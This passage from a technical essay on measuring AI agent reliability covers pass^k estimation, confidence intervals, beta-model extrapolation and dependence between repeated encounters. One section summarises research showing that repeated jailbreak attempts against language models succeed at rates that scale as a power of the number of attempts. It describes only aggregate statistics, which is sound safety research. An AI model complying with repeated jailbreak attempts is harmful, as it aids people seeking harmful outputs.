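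The evaluator should resample whole tasks and keep each task's runs together, because resampling from the pooled runs of all tasks treats them as independent. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examines all 52,104 runs on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Treating those runs as independent makes the confidence intervals half as wide as they should be, because results on the same task have correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. With five runs per task, a correlation of 0.75 makes the correct interval √(1 + 4 × 0.75) = 2 times as wide as one that assumes independence.

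Drawing runs with replacement inside each task would bring back the upward bias of the plug-in estimate, so the interval would sit too high.

Resampling also fails when no run on any task fails, because every draw gives 100% and the interval has no width. The zero-failure bound still works if n is the total number of runs across all tasks. For 50 randomly drawn tasks with eight successful runs each, the 95% lower bound on the average pass^8 for tasks like them is 0.05^(8/400), or 94%. The bound for any one of the 50 tasks alone is only 5%.

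Intervals based on the normal distribution can be too narrow for small benchmarks, as Milletarì and Kundu also caution. With only a few dozen tasks, an evaluator should treat the interval's limits as rough.

### A model before and after reinforcement learning

Milletarì and Kundu applied their method to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, comparing its results on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks before and after further training by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds.

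The improvement is clear at k = 1, where the average pass rate rose from 52% to 61%, with gains in all five simulated businesses.

| Business | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel and travel booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
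| Bank support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 | 1.2 |

Each version's average score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, but the gains have standard errors of only about 1 point. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so subtracting the scores task by task cancels the differences in difficulty between tasks. If the two booking scores were compared as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, and an evaluator could not be sure of the 9-point gain.

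The 95% intervals for the difference in pass@5 and pass@20 both include zero, and the two versions scored almost the same at k = 20. The training did not clearly increase the number of tasks the model can solve at least occasionally.

The tuned model also scored higher on pass^5 and pass^20, and Milletarì and Kundu conclude that it more consistently solves tasks it could already handle. This is plausible, because a higher pass rate with similar coverage has to come mostly from such tasks. But they give intervals for the differences in pass@k but not in pass^k, so the size of the gain in all-of-k success is less certain than that of the gain at k = 1.

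The average can also rise while some tasks get worse. The observed pass rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. For 164 tasks, the 95% interval for the change excluded zero, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Some of the 164 are doubtful, because the estimated error used in the intervals is zero for a task that passed or failed every run. A company that depends on a task that got worse should test it separately.

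### Are rankings by pass^k real?

On the Thinkingbox tasks, GPT-5.4 is ahead of GPT-6 Astra at k = 1 but behind it at k = 20, where Astra has 231 perfect tasks and GPT-5.4 has 128.

McNemar's test can check such a reversal from the tasks on which two agents disagree. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* uses it to compare two settings of one agent, and it works the same way for two agents. Let x be the number of tasks that only the first agent passed every time, and y the number that only the second did. If the agents are equally reliable, x and y should be similar, and the difference is significant at the 5% level when

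(x − y)² / (x + y) > 3.84

For Astra and GPT-5.4, x − y is 103. Even if the two models had no fully passed tasks in common, x + y would be 359 and the statistic would be about 30. The difference is therefore significant however many fully passed tasks they share.

Claude Opus 5 leads Astra by ten tasks, which would be significant only if the two models had different results on at most 26 tasks. Two models from different companies probably differ on many more, so the order of the top two is unsettled.

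In the study of desktop agents, the ranking also changed between k = 1 and k = 3. At temperature 0, the small Qwen model ranked first of three at k = 1, with 29.3% against 29.0% for UI-TARS-1.5 and 25.9% for OpenCUA, but last at k = 3. Qwen passed about 60 of the 361 tasks in all three runs, UI-TARS-1.5 about 74 and OpenCUA about 65, so the reversal could easily be chance. With ordinary sampling, these three models ranked in the same order at both values of k, as did GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5.

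Both rankings in *Beyond pass@1* use the pass rate at k = 1, so its finding that "capability and reliability rankings diverge substantially" doesn't compare k = 1 with a larger k. The capability ranking comes from tasks that take a person up to five minutes, and the reliability ranking from tasks that take two hours or more. GLM-4.5 Air, for example, fell from first place on the short tasks to fourth on the very long ones. Its lead on the short tasks was smaller than the margins of error, since it scored 94.9% and the next three models scored between 92.9% and 93.9%, with margins of 4 to 5 points.

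The text also says Llama 3.3 70B climbed from fifth or sixth place to third or fourth, but in the paper's own results table it ranks seventh on short tasks and sixth on very long ones. One reversal looks solid. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on short tasks (74.7% and 75.8%), but on very long tasks Llama passed 54.5% and Qwen 34.3%, and the intervals for those two scores don't overlap. This is evidence that task length can change a ranking, but not evidence about the effect of k.

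Milletarì and Kundu cite recent analyses of the uncertainty in pass^k, including *Are agent reliability rankings real?*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to ICLR 2027.

The LessWrong post found that agents on Terminal-Bench were fairly consistent from run to run. The main obstacle to a trustworthy ranking was that the benchmark had too few tasks to separate agents in neighbouring places. Changing the scaffold around the same model often affected the score more than the gap between the second- and third-ranked agents. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds.

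### The Bayesian alternative

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes ranking models by an estimate of p with an interval instead of by pass@k. Its Bayesian method starts from a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the results.

In the simplest version every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. After c passes in n runs, the estimate for the task is

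m = (c + 1) / (n + 2)

The model's score is the average of m over the tasks, and its variance is the sum of m(1 − m) over the tasks divided by T² × (n + 3). The evaluator uses the score and variance to compute a credible interval, a range that contains the true average with, for example, 95% probability, given the prior. A task with 20 passes in 20 runs gets m = 95.5%, so a perfect record no longer gives an error of zero.

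Hariri and colleagues advise evaluators not to declare a winner when two intervals overlap, but their own procedure is less strict. It ranks two neighbouring models differently when their scores differ by more than 1.645 standard errors of the difference. If both scores are equally uncertain, this threshold is 2.3 times the standard error of one score, whereas two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by 3.9 times that standard error.

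In a test with 11 simulated models answering 30 questions, two of the models had true average pass rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. With 80 runs per question, the method put these two in the right order 84% of the time, and it needed about 199 runs per question to reach 95% confidence. The rankings by pass@k and pass^k took longer to settle than the ranking by average pass rate, and the same happened with real models on four sets of competition mathematics problems. However, the correct order in these tests was defined as the order of the average pass rates, so the comparison can't show which score better identifies the model that succeeds every time.

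The method's main drawback is that, with the flat prior, its ranking always matches the pass@1 ranking. It would place GPT-5.4 above GPT-6 Astra, although Astra passed all 20 runs on 103 more tasks. The interval around the average is useful, but it is for a different quantity.

An evaluator could also use the flat prior to estimate pass^k, as in the earlier example with 8 passes in 10 runs. For a task with n clean runs, the estimate is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which is 51% for n = k = 20. That is a sensible guess for a single task about which nothing else is known, but it can be badly wrong over a whole benchmark. If an agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, its true pass^20 is 50%. With 20 runs per task, the flat prior gives 26%, and adding tasks doesn't reduce the error.

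The published interval also covers only the benchmark's own questions. Its width shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows, so it leaves out the uncertainty about the score on similar tasks.

A better prior can reduce the number of runs needed. Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models and their updated versions, using the old versions' results as the prior for the new ones. This improved the ranking when there were few new runs, but with more new runs, using too many old results made the ranking worse. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead learn the prior from the other tasks in the same benchmark.

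## Extrapolating to a k larger than the number of runs

The unbiased estimate needs at least k runs per task, and a company that wants a pass^100 or a pass^1,095 will rarely have run every task that often. To estimate the score for a larger k, an evaluator has to infer how often the agent fails on tasks where the test produced few or no failures. If the runs of one task are independent once its p is fixed, the difficulty is that p is unknown and differs from task to task. Encounters that tend to fail together are a separate problem.

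### Why no unbiased estimate exists when k exceeds n

An estimate for one task is a rule that assigns a number g(c) to each possible count of passes c. Its average over many repetitions of the evaluation is the sum over c of

g(c) × C(n,c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c)

Each term is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, so the sum is too. An unbiased estimate would need the sum to equal p^k for every p between 0 and 1. But if k is larger than n, the difference between p^k and the sum is a polynomial of degree k. It has at most k zeros, so the two can't be equal for every p in that range, and no rule g gives an unbiased estimate. Using the order of the passes and failures doesn't help either, because every sequence with c passes has the same probability.

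*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the same limit for pass@k from a theorem that Kolmogorov published in 1950. A function of p can be estimated without bias from n independent pass/fail results only if it is a polynomial of degree at most n. Both p^k and 1 − (1 − p)^k have degree k, so neither score can be estimated without bias when k is larger than n.

Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent runs each task once and passes 90% of them. It may have a pass probability p of 0.9 on every task, which makes pass^2 81%, or it may always pass 90% of the tasks and always fail the rest, which makes pass^2 90%. Running a million tasks once each would not distinguish these cases. With n runs per task, the chance of seeing c passes, averaged over tasks, depends only on the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are pass^1 to pass^n. Two benchmarks with the same n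 scores therefore produce statistically identical results, even if their scores differ at larger k. Milletarì and Kundu cite a 2026 paper by Pahan Dewasurendra, *Extrapolation is an assumption*, that studies such identification limits, along with confidence intervals, for pass@k. The same kind of limit applies to pass^k, because swapping the pass and fail labels turns one problem into the other.

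An evaluator can avoid extrapolation by running fewer tasks more times each. The 10,140 runs that each model made on the Thinkingbox benchmark would have been enough for 100 runs on each of 101 tasks. If the evaluator picks the 101 tasks at random, the share that pass all 100 runs is an unbiased estimate of the benchmark's pass^100, with a standard error of at most 5 points. The estimate is coarse, but it requires no assumption about how p varies.

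### Clean tasks are not perfect tasks

A task with p = 0.99 passes 8 of 8 runs 92% of the time. In a benchmark of 100 such tasks with eight runs each, about 92 tasks will pass every run, and the plug-in estimate scores each of these 100% at every k. The other eight or so add almost nothing at k = 100, since (7/8)^100 is about two in a million. The benchmark's estimated score is therefore about 92% at both k = 100 and k = 1,000, while the true values are 37% and 0.004%.

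A curve of plug-in scores flattens like this once k is well past n, whether or not the agent has any perfect tasks, so the flat part doesn't show that there are tasks the agent never fails. Claude Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 Thinkingbox tasks, which would keep its plug-in score above 47% at any k, but 20 clean runs are weak evidence that it would always pass a given task. A task with p = 0.97 has a 54% chance of passing 20 runs out of 20 and a 5% chance of passing 100 out of 100.

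The error is larger when harms are rare. An agent that destroys the database once in 1,000 clean-ups on average has a 98% chance of getting through 20 test runs without doing so, but only a 33% chance of getting through a year of about 1,100 clean-ups.

### Bounds that hold without a model

Even without assumptions about how p varies between tasks, the scores up to pass^n put limits on the later ones.

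The upper limit is simple. Each extra run can only turn a success into a failure, so pass^k is at most pass^n.

For the lower limit, let r be the ratio pass^n / pass^(n−1). This is the probability that a run passes when the n − 1 runs before it on the same randomly chosen task all passed. The average of p^(n−1) × (p − r)² over the tasks can't be negative, since no task contributes a negative amount. Multiplying out the square gives

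pass^(n+1) − 2r × pass^n + r² × pass^(n−1) ≥ 0

By the definition of r, r × pass^(n−1) equals pass^n, so the last term is r × pass^n and the inequality becomes

pass^(n+1) ≥ r × pass^n

The next ratio is therefore at least as large as r. The same argument applies at every later step, and multiplying the k − n steps together gives

pass^k ≥ pass^n × (pass^n / pass^(n−1))^(k−n)

The ratio of each pass^k score to the one before it can't fall as k grows. The agent tends to fail early on tasks it handles unreliably, so a longer run of successes makes it more likely that the task is one the agent handles well.

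Suppose pass^7 is 0.27 and pass^8 is 0.25, roughly GPT-4o's scores on τ-bench's retail tasks. The ratio of pass^8 to pass^7 is 0.926. Multiplying pass^8 by this ratio once for each of the 92 additional runs gives a lower limit for pass^100 of 0.25 × 0.926^92, or about 0.0002. The upper limit is 0.25, so these two scores are compatible with a pass^100 anywhere from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 4.

The lower limit is easy to estimate from published counts. If F tasks passed all n runs and S tasks passed all but one, the unbiased estimates give

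r = F / (F + S/n)

Claude Opus 5 has F = 241, n = 20 and an unpublished S. If S were 20, r would be 0.996 and the lower limit for its pass^100 would be about 34%. If S were 40, the lower limit would be about 25%. The upper limit is 47.5% in either case. The number of tasks that failed exactly once matters most for estimating how many perfect tasks would fail in later runs, and a benchmark that publishes only the number of perfect tasks omits it.

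These limits hold for the true scores, but an evaluator has only estimates. When S is 20, chance alone could easily have made it 15 or 25. If S is 0, r is 1 and the two limits coincide, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. In that case, it is safer to report the zero-failure bound, computed from the total number of clean runs.

### The beta model

To get a single figure instead of a range, an evaluator has to assume something about how p varies between tasks. The usual assumption is a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. The density at p is proportional to

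p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

When α = β = 1, all values of p are equally common. When both parameters are below 1, most tasks have p near 0 or near 1. The smaller β is, the more tasks have p near 1.

The average of p under this distribution is α/(α + β). Weighting the density by p, which is what selecting the tasks that passed a run amounts to, gives another beta distribution with α + 1 in place of α. The chance that the second run also passes is therefore (α + 1)/(α + β + 1), and so on:

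pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

To fit the model, the evaluator chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A task drawn at random has c passes in n runs with probability

C(n,c) × B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, which most statistical software provides. Multiplying these probabilities over all tasks gives the likelihood to maximise. Tasks may have different numbers of runs.

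With α = 0.83 and β = 0.53 the model reproduces a pass@1 of 61%, a pass^7 of 27% and a pass^8 of 25%. It gives a pass^100 of 6.8%. But quite different benchmarks have the same three scores:

| How p varies between tasks | pass@1 | pass^7 | pass^8 | pass^20 | pass^100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46% of tasks have p = 0.927, 54% have p = 0.34 | 61% | 27% | 25% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.83, β = 0.53 | 61% | 27% | 25% | 16% | 6.8% |
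| 18.5% have p = 1, 55.5% have p = 0.765, 26% have p = 0 | 61% | 27% | 25% | 19% | 18.5% |

Between k = 2 and k = 6, the three benchmarks' scores never differ by more than about 5 points, so they would be hard to tell apart with eight runs on a hundred or so tasks. At k = 100, the highest score is nearly 800 times the lowest. The beta figure isn't wrong, but it comes mostly from the choice of statistical model.

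The model also corrects the estimate for tasks that passed every run. If a task passed all n runs, the chance that it also passes the next k is pass^(n+k) / pass^n. Under the fitted distribution, a task that passed all eight of its runs has a 26% chance of passing all of the next 100, while the plug-in estimate is 100%.

### The score falls as a power of k

For one task, p^k falls exponentially. At p = 0.927, going from 100 runs to 200 divides the score by about 2,000. The average over a beta distribution falls far more slowly. When k is large, the product above is close to

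pass^k ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(α) × k^(−β)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With β = 0.53, each tenfold increase in k divides the score by about 3.4, so the model gives 6.8% at k = 100 and 2.0% at k = 1,000.

When a task's success rate p is near 1, p^k is close to e^(−k(1−p)). A task therefore contributes nearly its full weight to pass^k if its failure rate is well below 1/k, and almost nothing if it is well above. This makes pass^k roughly the share of tasks with a failure rate below 1/k. If success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution across tasks, that share shrinks in proportion to (1/k)^β. At k = 1,000, only tasks with a failure rate of about 0.1% or less contribute much to the score.

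Two models in Thinkingbox show how much β matters. Claude Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.5% and pass^20 of 47.5% fit a beta distribution with a β of about 0.1, which predicts a pass^100 of 40%. Kimi-K3's pass@1 of 57.4% and unbiased pass^20 of 13.4% give a β of about 0.56 and a predicted pass^100 of 5.5%. If the beta model holds, Claude Opus 5's score would go from 3.5 times Kimi-K3's at k = 20 to about seven times at k = 100.

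The power law was first observed for pass@k, in studies that made thousands of attempts per problem. The negative logarithm of the average pass@k, which is close to 1 − pass@k when pass@k is high, fell as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained why, using data from Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems, and from jailbreaking attacks (attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request) on several commercial models with 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, as expected. The average fell as a power of k because a few problems had tiny success probabilities and stayed unsolved after many attempts.

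They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows k^(−b) for large k exactly when the density of p near 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The equivalent condition for pass^k is that the density near p = 1 behaves like (1 − p)^(b−1). A beta distribution has this shape with b = β, but the theorem applies to any distribution that behaves this way near p = 1.

The score behaves differently if the density has another shape near p = 1. When a share of the tasks has p exactly 1, pass^k levels off at that share. When no task has p above, say, 0.95, pass^k eventually falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found the second pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its resistance to jailbreaking fell faster than any power law because every prompt succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, leaving none that almost never worked.

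This jailbreaking result already concerns an all-of-k score. If a run passes when the model resists the attack, the probability that the model resists all k attempts is 1 minus the attack success rate after k attempts. For most of the models tested, this probability fell as a power of k. The attacks were deliberate, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent causes harm on ordinary requests.

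### How well forecasts have done

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, ran the most direct test of such forecasts, on pass@k. They used 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from programming contests, competition mathematics and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They fitted each forecasting method to a small part of the data and compared its forecasts, for k up to 1,000, with the score computed from all 10,000 attempts per problem. In the main comparison, the methods had 10,000 attempts in total across all problems, which is fewer than 100 per problem.

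The beta model, fitted by maximum likelihood, came closest to the true score across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The most common alternative, fitting a straight line through the measured scores on logarithmic axes, performed poorly and often predicted success rates above 100%. This method treats the scores at different k as independent data points, although they come from the same attempts. It also assumes a power law, which often appears only at values of k beyond those measured.

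The second alternative was Schaeffer and colleagues' method, which sorts the problems' observed success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to the bins. In their simulations, it recovered the exponent of the power law with about a tenth of the error of a straight-line fit, or with 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts. Those simulations drew the success rates from a scaled beta distribution, which is one of the shapes the method fits. In the later test, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k because the bins put too much weight on the hardest problems. If it were applied to pass^k by swapping the success and failure labels, it would put too much weight on the most reliable tasks and so overestimate the score.

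Kazdan and colleagues give exact errors for a simulation with k = 1,000 and 256 attempts split equally among 64 problems, whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The root mean squared error was 0.4 percentage points for the beta model and 17 points for the binned method. The beta model's result is less impressive than it looks because an even spread is itself a beta distribution, which made the model exactly right by construction, and because the true pass@1,000 averages 99.9%. If successes and failures are swapped, the same task becomes estimating a pass^1,000 of 0.1% with an error of 0.4 points.

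A second simulation is more troubling for pass^k. Half the problems had a success rate of 30% and half were impossible, so the true pass@k levels off at 50%. With equal numbers of attempts per problem, the fitted model couldn't distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and its forecast was too high. The equivalent benchmark for pass^k has half its tasks at p = 1 and half at p = 0.7. The beta distribution with the same average and spread gives a pass^100 of about 10%, where the true value is 50%. The model is far too pessimistic here but far too optimistic for the first benchmark in the earlier table. The evaluator could notice the error here, because the fitted pass^8 is 45% and the true one is 53%. Comparing the fitted curve with the unbiased estimates at every k up to n requires no extra runs.

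Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that more attempts don't remove this kind of error. As the number of attempts grows, their forecast converges to the score of the best-fitting beta distribution, which may differ from the true score. They also couldn't measure success rates below about one in 10,000 with their data.

#### Spending runs where they matter

The same study proposes a way to distribute a fixed number of attempts. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Hard problems therefore get more attempts, which is useful because at large k only their outcomes are uncertain.

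For pass^k, the rule reverses. The next run should go to the task with the fewest failures so far. If the evaluator knew each p, the ideal number of runs on a task would be proportional to

√((1 − p) × p^(2k−1))

which is the formula from Kazdan and colleagues with p and 1 − p exchanged. It is largest when the failure rate is 1/(2k), or 0.5% for k = 100. Tasks that have already failed several times in 20 runs deserve almost no further runs, since their pass^100 is practically zero whatever their exact p.

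In simulations, this rule helped most when there were many easy problems and only a few hard ones, and hardly at all when most were hard. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to separate the rule's benefit from the benefit of the better fitting method. By the same logic, the rule would help an evaluator of pass^k find a few highly reliable tasks among many unreliable ones, but would help little with an agent that is nearly perfect everywhere. The beta fit remains valid when the number of runs depends on earlier results, but the unbiased formula doesn't, because it assumes that the evaluator fixed n in advance.

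#### Learning from the other tasks

The beta model is an example of partial pooling. A case study from Stan, a language for statistical modelling, compares partial pooling with two other ways to treat repeated pass/fail trials on several items. Complete pooling assumes that all items have the same success rate, and no pooling treats each item as unrelated to the others. Partial pooling estimates from the data how similar the items are, and pulls each item's estimate towards the others accordingly. For pass^k, complete pooling gives the average success rate raised to the power k. No pooling leaves the evaluator with only eight runs per task, which are too few to show how reliable the agent is on a task it passed every time.

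Verine and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply partial pooling to three coding benchmarks, CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval, to forecast the pass@k curve from a few samples per task. The benchmarks behaved differently, and adding an explicit share of tasks with a success rate of zero was most informative where many tasks had rates at or near zero. The paper also proposes a measure of how much further sampling is likely to help, but cautions that its meaning depends on the fitted prior.

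The counterpart for pass^k is a share w of tasks with p exactly 1, and a beta distribution for the rest:

pass^k = w + (1 − w) × (the beta formula)

Adding this term would fix the example in which half the tasks are perfect, but at large k the beta part fades and the forecast becomes w. No finite test can establish that p is 1 rather than 0.9999, yet the chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a failure is 100% for the first and only 37% for the second. The term belongs in the model only if there is a reason to think some tasks can't fail, for instance because a program outside the agent blocks the harmful action.

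A forecast also needs an interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds no clear way to build one for pass@k over a whole dataset with standard non-Bayesian methods, and suggests a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the tasks' success rates come from a common distribution that is itself uncertain. For k up to n, resampling tasks works well enough. Beyond n, the interval from resampling covers uncertainty about α and β but not about whether the beta shape is right, and the choice of shape mattered far more in the three-benchmark table.

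#### Does accuracy on pass@k carry over?

The formulas for forecasting pass@k also give exact formulas for pass^k. An evaluator can swap every pass and failure, run software written for pass@k, and subtract the result from 1. Whether the two forecasts are equally accurate has to be tested. A pass@k forecast depends on the tasks with p near 0, and a pass^k forecast on those with p near 1, so a model of how p varies across tasks can fit well at one end of the range and badly at the other.

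The Thinkingbox results of Li and colleagues allow a check. For each model, one can find the beta distribution that reproduces the measured pass@1 and pass@20, which describe the average and the low end, and see what pass^20 it implies:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 implied by the beta distribution | Unbiased pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 52.6% | 47.5% |
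| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 12.7% | 7.5% |

The distribution is nearly right for Kimi-K3, about 5 points too high for Claude Opus 5, and about 70% too high for Qwen3.8-27B, whose score has a standard error of only 1.2 points. These errors occur at k = 20, which requires no extrapolation. Fitting to the full counts would do better than fitting to two scores, but two parameters can't fit both ends of every model's distribution, and a maximum-likelihood fit doesn't give extra weight to the end that matters for pass^k.

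Evaluators can test the forecast on their own benchmark, as Kazdan and colleagues did. With 20 runs per task, an evaluator can fit the model to the first five, forecast pass^20, and compare the result with the unbiased estimate from all 20. If the forecast is inaccurate at four times the number of runs used to fit the model, there is little reason to trust one for k = 100 or 1,095. If it is accurate, a forecast for k = 80 from all 20 runs extrapolates by the same factor, though it still depends on tasks with failure rates that the first test couldn't measure.

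#### Forecasts for a whole deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the related problem of predicting how the risk of a harmful behaviour grows as the number of queries increases from a test set to a full deployment. It takes the probability that each test query elicits the behaviour, fits an extreme-value distribution (a standard model for the largest values in a sample), and extends a line on logarithmic axes to larger numbers of queries. The paper argues that testing on billions of queries is intractable, while forecasting for billions needs only slightly more extrapolation.

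The method deals with failures directly, so it applies to destructive actions without swapping success and failure. But it forecasts risk across a deployment's varied queries, which the most dangerous queries determine, whereas the safest tasks determine pass^k at large k because the most dangerous ones stop contributing to the score almost immediately. An agent could therefore have a respectable pass^1,000 and still be almost certain to cause harm somewhere in a large deployment. The vendor of the server agent needs the deployment forecast, while a single company with one server layout needs pass^k.

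The paper notes that its forecasts require test queries that resemble those in deployment. Past usage or a small beta test can supply such queries only if users keep asking for similar things. The evaluation set may also contain no queries from the dangerous end of the distribution. The forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, and the paper lists adding them as a possible improvement. It also suggests updating the forecast during deployment as new evidence arrives, so that the developer can check whether the extrapolation still fits. A company that tracks its agent's failures can do the same for pass^k, since every encounter that someone checks adds a run to n.

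## When repeated encounters are not independent

Suppose an agent passes 95% of its encounters with a situation, averaged over all customers, and each customer meets the situation 20 times. If the encounters are independent, a customer has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of seeing no failures. If they are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 0% if every customer sees exactly one failure, and 95% if 19 in 20 customers never see a failure and the rest see only failures. The average pass rate and the expected number of failures per customer are the same in all these cases, so neither can be used to distinguish them.

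### Conditions that last for the whole series

A shared condition is anything common to several encounters that changes p for all of them, such as a prompt template or a model version. Suppose half the companies that use an agent have a template that gives p = 1.0, the other half have one that gives p = 0.9, and no company ever changes its template. The average p is still 0.95, but the chance that a randomly chosen company gets 20 successes in a row is

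(1.0^20 + 0.9^20) / 2 = (100% + 12%) / 2 = 56%

Jensen's inequality explains why the answer is above 36%. Let m be the average p. The curve p^k bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at m:

p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

Averaging both sides over the companies removes the last term, because p − m averages to zero. The average of p^k is therefore at least m^k. Differences between tasks raise a benchmark's pass^k for the same reason, but here a single task's p differs between companies.

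The size of the effect depends on how long a condition lasts. The hosting company's agent clears disk space 1,095 times a year. Suppose each new version has a 10% chance of being faulty, and that a faulty version destroys the database in 1% of clean-ups while a sound version never does. The average harm probability is then 0.001 per clean-up, as in the earlier examples.

| How often the version changes | Versions in a year | Chance of a harmless year |
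|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 90% |
| Every quarter | 4 | 67% |
| Every month | 12 | 48% |
| Every week | 52 | 37% |
| Before every clean-up | 1,095 | 33% |

Only the last row agrees with p^k. The expected number of lost databases is 1.1 in every row, but for a company that never updates, the losses are concentrated in the one case in ten where its version is faulty.

If a vendor's 1,000 customers all run the same version all year, the expected total is still 1,095 losses, but the actual total would be zero with 90% probability and about 10,950 otherwise. With independent encounters, the total would almost always be between 1,030 and 1,160. An insurer that covers the whole deployment therefore has to know whether the vendor's customers share a version.

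### Conditions that change within the series

Now suppose every customer has 18 encounters with p = 1.0 and two with p = 0.5. This could happen to an accounting agent that handles 20 batches of invoices a month, two of which always fall at month end, when other staff have locked some of the records. The average p is again 0.95, but the chance of 20 successes is

1.0^18 × 0.5^2 = 25%

This is below 36% because of the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. For two encounters with probabilities m + d and m − d, the chance that both succeed is m² − d², which is largest when d is zero. In a longer series, moving any two unequal probabilities closer together without changing their sum also raises the product. The product of k probabilities with mean m is therefore largest, at m^k, when they are all equal.

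The 25% holds only because every customer has exactly two bad encounters. If each encounter instead had an independent 10% chance of being bad, the answer would return to 36%, since about 12% of customers would have no bad encounters, which cannot happen under the fixed schedule.

Such changes matter much less for rare harms. If a year's risk falls entirely in one tenth of the hosting company's clean-ups, each with a harm probability of 0.01, the chance of a harmless year is 33.3%, compared with 33.4% if the risk is spread evenly over all of them. When every failure probability is small, the score depends almost entirely on their sum. Lasting conditions that the clean-ups share can still raise the chance of a harmless year from 33% to 90%.

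### Only the record before the first failure matters

Whatever the dependence, the probability that all k encounters succeed is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds, given that the first did) × … × P(last succeeds, given that all the others did)

Encounters after a failure do not affect this product. Suppose an agent passes each encounter with probability 0.98 until its first failure, which corrupts a customer's records so that every later encounter also fails. The chance of 20 successes is 0.98^20, or 67%. But the average pass rate over 20 encounters is 81%, because it includes the later failures caused by the first one. Raising that average to the twentieth power gives 1.6% instead of 67%.

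If the first failure instead ends the series, for instance because the customer leaves, no later failures occur and the pooled pass rate in the logs is the correct 98%. A company estimating p from its logs should therefore count each customer's encounters only up to and including the first failure.

Failures that leave damage behind seem common. Wang and colleagues annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 31% of them, an agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The study looked within single runs, so it doesn't show how often the damage reaches the next encounter.

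A company with enough customers can estimate the all-of-20 score without modelling the dependence. The estimate is the share with no failure among customers who have each had 20 encounters. One customer's encounters can depend on each other in any way, as long as the customers are reasonably independent of one another. With 100 such customers, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points.

### How often hosted models change

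Most companies reach a model through a provider's API. The provider can change the model's weights, safety rules or servers without changing the API's address. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that such a silent update is permanent, unlike a temporary dip in performance. Encounters before and after the update therefore involve different versions of the system.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this happens. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (models as served by particular providers) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to its first output token. A lasting shift in those probabilities means something behind the endpoint has changed. In tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of further training.

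They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models. The rate was 2.2 changes per endpoint a year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes occur at random, an endpoint has an 11% chance of going a year without one at Fireworks and a 45% chance at Chutes. The method detects changes in a model but doesn't measure whether its success rate changed. It works only where the provider publishes token probabilities, which was the case for about 23% of the endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter.

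Even a model that doesn't change may perform differently at different hours, for example because a provider saves computing power when demand is high. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) tested this by giving one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers averaged 0.63 out of 1 and showed no long-term trend. Tschisgale and Wulff attribute 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by 0.14 between their highest and lowest points.

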